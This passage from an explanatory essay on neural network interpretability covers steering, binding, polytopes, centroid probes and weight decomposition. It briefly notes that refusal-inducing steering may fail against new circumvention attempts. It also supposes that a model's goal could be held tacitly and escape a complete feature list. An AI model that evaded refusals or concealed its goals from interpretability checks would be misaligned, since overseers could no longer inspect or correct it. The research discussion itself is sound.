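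Timing could also explain the failure. The probe read the last token of finished answers, after the model had already made the mistake. At the end of the question, before the model had started to answer, a probe reached only 54.4 percent, where guessing gives 50. Much of the signal may therefore reflect a mistake the model has already made. Since overthinking is defined over ten separate attempts, there may also be no single variable for it within any one attempt.

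The signal was still useful when read from the activations. Liu trained a related probe to predict whether a finished answer was correct, and it performed somewhat better than five standard measures of the model's uncertainty. Its predictions could help decide when to withhold an answer.

### What a failed attempt can show

Failed steering shows only that a particular change, at one layer of one model, doesn't have the expected effect on the inputs tested. It can fail even if the feature is stored exactly as the linear combination requires, because later layers may not use it. Suppose every activation is c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2, where f_1 and f_2 are orthogonal, and later layers depend only on c_2. A probe can then recover c_1 perfectly, but adding any amount of f_1 doesn't change the output.

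Changing a model's output by adding a vector also does not prove that the model stores the feature linearly. Any vector can change the output if it alters something that later layers use, and a large enough vector can do so in ways that have little to do with the model's normal computation. Joshi and colleagues add that a change that makes a model refuse requests in tests may fail against new attempts to get around it.

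When adding a fixed vector has no effect, researchers can learn more from the failure if they can rule out a poor choice of layer or position. One way is to replace the entire activation with one from an input that has the desired property. If this also has no effect, the experiment is in the wrong place and doesn't show how the model stores the feature. If the full replacement works but no fixed vector does at any reasonable strength, the model probably doesn't use a single direction for the feature there. The feature might be spread over several directions or lie on a curve, as the days of the week do.

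A rival description that predicts which edit should work is better still, and Csordás and colleagues had one in the onion code. Linear edits failed on their smallest GRUs, but that alone could have meant that the researchers had looked in the wrong subspaces. Edits based on the onion code succeeded, and the two results together are good evidence that these networks store position as magnitude.

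## What a sum of features leaves out

If researchers had found every feature direction in a layer and could read every coefficient without error, they would know which features were present in an input. They might still not know which of those features belonged together or how the network used them.

### Which shape is red?

If a layer only adds up the features in a picture, a picture of a red square and a blue circle gives the activation f_red + f_square + f_blue + f_circle. A picture of a blue square and a red circle has the same four features and therefore gives the same activation. No later layer that works from this activation alone can distinguish the two pictures.

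Researchers call this the binding problem. If the two pictures are equally likely, the missing information is one bit. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure how much information a model's activations contain about which features go together. They point out that vision transformers often assign a feature to the wrong object, especially when objects share features.

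Wattenberg and Viégas make the same point about relations. Adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector can't show which animal is sitting on the other. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are inherently limited in representing such relations. The problem also affects Olah's comparison with computer programs, because most programs organize their variables into structures such as ordered lists and trees, and a plain sum of features has no such structure.

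### Slots, copies and products

A network could avoid the problem by giving each object its own slot. If x is the sum of the first object's features and y is the sum of the second's, the layer stores

a = Ax + By

where A and B are fixed matrices. In the table, the four features are coordinates in the order red, blue, square, circle. A copies the first object into the first half of a longer vector, and B copies the second object into the second half. The last row shows a different solution, with one coordinate for each colored shape.

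| Code | Red square, blue circle | Blue square, red circle |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| One slot per object | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1) |
| One feature per colored shape | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

With slots, the dot product of the activation with A f_red is 1 if the first object is red and 0 if it isn't. In a real layer, the slots could share the same coordinates. If A and B are random rotations of a high-dimensional space, A f_red and B f_red are nearly orthogonal, so the slots interfere only a little. Attention layers do something similar when they multiply vectors from other positions by a matrix and add the result to the residual stream.

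The activation is still a weighted sum, A f_red + A f_square + B f_blue + B f_circle. But there are now twice as many directions, and a sparse autoencoder would probably list "red, first object" and "red, second object" as unrelated features. Wattenberg and Viégas call these copies echo features. The matrices A and B could also encode a tree if the network applied them again at each branching. A tree with three levels of branching has eight leaves, so each feature could have eight copies at the leaves alone. If researchers found one matrix that turned many features into their copies, they would have good evidence for this kind of code and could shorten their list of features.

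The code in the last row is an outer product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another and so needs far more room. For two vectors the size of GPT-3's residual stream, it has about 151 million entries, so a network would have to compress it. With m features, there are also m² possible pairs, and some will be too rare for an autoencoder to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", where each concept might be common enough to find but the combination might not. They report that a study of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, found little sign of such codes.

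A language model can also spread a relation over several tokens. For example, the vectors for "red" and "square" might both contain one ID, while those for "blue" and "circle" contain another. Wattenberg and Viégas cite evidence from Feng and Steinhardt that some models do this. The model only has to check whether two IDs match, so the IDs could differ from text to text. A researcher looking for a fixed meaning in one token's activation might find none.

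### Binding in language models

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found a more regular code in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. In one of their texts, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. "Berlin" belongs to the second person and the second relation, so its indices are (2, 2). A linear map could recover both indices from the middle-layer activation for "Berlin", using only two to five directions. Along the top two directions, the activations formed a grid with a cell for each pair of indices.

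The models also used this grid. Shifting the relation index in a question made the original answer less likely and the answer in the neighboring cell more likely. Disturbing the grid's directions greatly reduced accuracy, while disturbing random directions had little or no effect. In these texts, then, binding is just two more coefficients, each with its own direction. Ordinary prose may require more than a grid, because the texts were computer-generated and fairly regular.

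In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found something closer to slots in Qwen3-32B. They gave the model descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits. During each description, probes could decode both the current character's trait and the previous one's, from largely orthogonal directions. These directions resemble echo features, but one set doesn't seem to be a rotated copy of the other. A rotation would preserve the pattern of similarities among the traits, and the two patterns correlated at only 0.34. This comparison used the probes' weights, which may differ from the directions in which the model writes the traits.

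The model used the second slot for only some tasks. Changing the slot's contents affected the answer to "Who came after Alice?" but had almost no effect when the model was asked to name the tall character, even though a probe could read that information from the slot.

Bogdan and Lindsey also tested sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which push a model to store two relations on the word "food". Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance. Most models were nearly perfect when each relation had its own sentence, so they understood the individual facts. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually succeeded on the combined sentences, but the experiments don't show how.

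The binding problem therefore rules out a plain sum of "red", "square", "blue" and "circle", but not a sum that includes slots or indices. The best reply to the objection is to keep the equation and add these features to the list. With IDs, researchers also have to compare activations from different tokens to find the relation.

### Structure that the network doesn't use

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq distinguish the features of the activations, which help describe the activations' statistical structure, from the features of the model, which the model uses in its computation. A method that examines one layer's activations in isolation, such as PCA or an ordinary sparse autoencoder, may find the features of the activations instead of the features of the model.

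Activations inherit patterns from the data. Suppose a network's two inputs always lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats them as unrelated. The curve will still appear in the activations, and a researcher who studies it will learn about the data instead of the network. Inherited patterns may also explain why features from an untrained GPT-2 could get plausible descriptions, a problem reflected in the title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025).

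A decomposition can also miss a variable that the network uses. Chughtai and Bushnaq's example is a group of ten neurons whose weighted sum approximates x². The same problem arises with two neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), if the next layer adds their outputs to get |x|. The activation is (2, 0) when x is 2 and (0, 2) when x is −2. The sparsest description uses the direction (1, 0) for positive numbers and (0, 1) for negative numbers, but the network uses only (1, 1), whose dot product with the activation is |x|.

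The activations don't show that (1, 1) is special. That information is in the next layer's weights, where it is easy to find in a network this small. It would be much harder to find in Chughtai and Bushnaq's larger example, a layer with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, each using ten neurons. The unused directions might also look meaningful, because they would be active on inputs related to the right function.

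In a discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a reader objected that researchers can sometimes detect the right structure from activations alone. For example, if a layer stores colors and shapes separately, its activations divide into two independent parts. A co-author replied that this structure could be present without the model using it, but agreed that the post's argument isn't decisive.

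A stronger reply is that researchers can look beyond the activations themselves. Nanda and colleagues used probes to find directions for the Othello board, then edited the board state represented in the activations, and the model's predicted legal moves changed to match. Such experiments can confirm that a network uses a particular direction, but they can't easily show that a whole dictionary matches the network's own variables. The objection applies to a way of searching for features, not to the assumption that activations are sums of them. In the two-neuron example, every activation is a weighted sum under either description, so we need to look at the next layer to choose between them.

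### When more of a feature means something else

In Olah's account of linearity, a larger coefficient means more of the same feature. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* questions whether this holds in later layers. Suppose an activation (a_1, a_2) goes into two neurons that compute ReLU(a_1) and ReLU(2a_1 + a_2 − 3). A feature with direction (1, 0) and coefficient z produces the activation (z, 0). Below z = 1.5, the second neuron is off, and each extra unit of the feature adds (1, 0) to the next layer. Above 1.5, each extra unit adds (1, 2). If the second neuron detects something else, a large coefficient on this feature will make that other thing appear to be present.

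On each side of the threshold, the layer is a linear map plus a constant. Every ReLU neuron divides the activation space in two, so a large network divides it into an enormous number of flat-sided regions, called polytopes. A direction is guaranteed to have the same effect only within one polytope. When researchers scaled up an image classifier's activation for a photograph of a cougar, without changing its direction, the classifier labeled the photograph a cheetah.

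The evidence that these regions matter for meaning is mixed. In InceptionV1, boundaries were slightly denser between the activations of images from different classes than between those from the same class. An untrained network didn't show this difference. The researchers also expected that scaling an activation would change its predicted class where it crossed many boundaries, but the class often changed at large scales, where there were few.

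The same paper contains the best reply. In GPT-2 Small, directions found with NMF mostly kept one recognizable meaning across different regions. Neighboring regions differ by only one neuron, so the network usually treats them similarly. The researchers describe their account as a modification of the features-as-directions view. It adds a range within which a coefficient keeps its meaning, so there is good reason for caution when steering at ten times a feature's highest observed value. Replacing directions with polytopes would be difficult, because there are far too many polytopes to examine and the researchers don't yet have a way to turn them into separate features.

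### Directions in the network's response

Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, hypothesize that features are linear directions among vectors called centroids, rather than among activations. For each input, they calculate how much a small change in each entry of the activation would change each output of the next part of the network. These numbers form a table called the Jacobian, and the centroid is the sum of its rows. In the example with two neurons, the centroid is (1, 0) below the threshold and (3, 1) above it, where the second neuron adds (2, 1).

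Walker and colleagues tested this by giving one of ten colors to each picture in FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. In some versions the color helped identify the item, and in others it was random. Probes on the activations could detect the color even when it was useless for the task, while probes on the centroids could detect it only to the extent that it was useful. The method also worked on language models. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes for truthfulness transferred better to new datasets when they used centroids, and calculating the centroids took only 10 to 15 percent longer than extracting activations.

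Researchers could have learned the same thing from the activations by changing the color direction and checking the output. A centroid can also miss an entry that the network uses. If raising the entry increases one output and decreases another by the same amount, the two effects cancel in the sum. In a ReLU network, all activations in the same region have the same centroid, so it can't show differences in a feature's strength within that region.

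Walker and colleagues present their hypothesis as an alternative to the linear representation hypothesis, but both could be true. The linear representation hypothesis concerns what a layer contains, while theirs concerns how the network responds to it.

### Decomposing the weights

Decomposing a network's parameters is a more direct way to find out what it does. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that if training encodes a network's mechanisms in its weights, it makes sense to look for them there. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes the goal as a set of parts that add up to the original weights. Each part should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input.

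Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed the latest version of this method. They write each weight matrix as a sum:

W ≈ u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

Each term takes the dot product of the incoming activation with v_c and multiplies u_c by the result. A second network estimates which terms are necessary for each input. Training then removes the other terms, partly or completely, in many combinations, and penalizes any change in the model's output. Some of these combinations come from a search for the ones that change the output most.

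Training includes combinations in which some of the supposedly unnecessary parts remain in place. Without these combinations, the method could reach a trivial solution, much as an oversized autoencoder can, by learning a separate set of weights for every training example and treating all the other sets as unnecessary. When some of those other sets remain in place, they interfere with the output, so training steers away from this solution.

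Bushnaq and colleagues used the method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 terms, but the decomposition used about 10,000, with an average of 205 at each position in the text. When they varied the number of available terms from half to four times the original, the number in use barely changed, whereas the number of features that transcoders used grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. The count therefore depends less on a choice researchers make in advance, though other training settings could still affect it.

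The method can also divide up attention layers, which activation-based methods have struggled with. In one layer, a single pair of terms made the model attend to recent tokens through several attention heads. A researcher who studied each head separately would have missed what they had in common.

As a further test, the researchers changed a term active at the start of emoticons so that it pushed the model's output toward the letter "o". The model then tended to produce surprised faces, such as ":o". But ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, and the researchers had picked a task that looked easy.

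The decomposition is still far from exact. With only the terms that the decomposition marks as necessary, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8 to 12 percent of its training. A short search for harmful combinations of the other terms found some that moderately changed the model's predictions, and a longer search found some that ruined them. The model is also very small by current standards.

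Interpreting a network still requires data, even when we have its weights. A reader of Chughtai and Bushnaq's post pointed out that even if we know everything about how a classifier separates A from B, we can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are. Bushnaq and colleagues also interpret their terms partly by looking at the texts that activate them.

Parameter decomposition is compatible with the idea that activations are sums of features, but doesn't assume it. The output of a decomposed matrix is (v_1 · a) u_1 + (v_2 · a) u_2 + …, plus a small remainder. This is a linear combination in which the vectors that read from the input (v_i) and write to the output (u_i) come from the weights. Unlike in a sparse autoencoder, unneeded terms can be nonzero, as long as the model still works without them.

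### Knowledge without a variable

Smith argues that a network can represent something without having a variable for it. He borrows a distinction between explicit and tacit representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program could store the rule for moving a knight and look it up when needed. But something must then apply the rule, and if that always required another stored rule, the program would never move. At some point it has to act correctly without consulting a stored rule. A network's weights could likewise produce legal knight moves without any activation that represents the rule.

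Smith's clearest example is AlphaZero, which may prefer one move to another because of a search that looks many moves ahead. Some variable must represent the choice, but the reasons for it are spread across the whole search. Similarly, many animals behave as if they wanted as many descendants as possible, although nothing in them represents that goal. If a model pursued a goal in this way, a complete list of its features might not include it.

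He also argues that finding a feature often only postpones the explanation. Finding a feature for Arabic text doesn't explain how the network recognizes Arabic. The feature might respond to individual letters or depend on grammar. Other variables may make sense only as part of a computation, like a counter that records how many times a program has repeated a step. Researchers who looked only at the inputs that activate such a variable would have trouble understanding it.

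The AlphaZero example is weaker than it looks because the search is ordinary code that runs outside the neural network and explicitly records the positions it has explored. Smith offers the example only to show that tacit knowledge is possible, and would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights.

The linear combination describes what one layer's activation contains, which need not include every fact about the network's behavior. The attention head that raised the probability of "keep … in bay" had no variable for that mistake, which followed from its weights. Even if every variable in a network had a direction, much of the network's behavior could still follow from the weights without any variable representing it.

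Smith's argument is therefore consistent with the equation, but not with the stronger claim that a complete list of features would completely describe the network. Decomposing the weights might recover some tacit rules, such as the one for attending to recent tokens. But a rule that results from hundreds of small habits may not correspond to any single part of the weights either.
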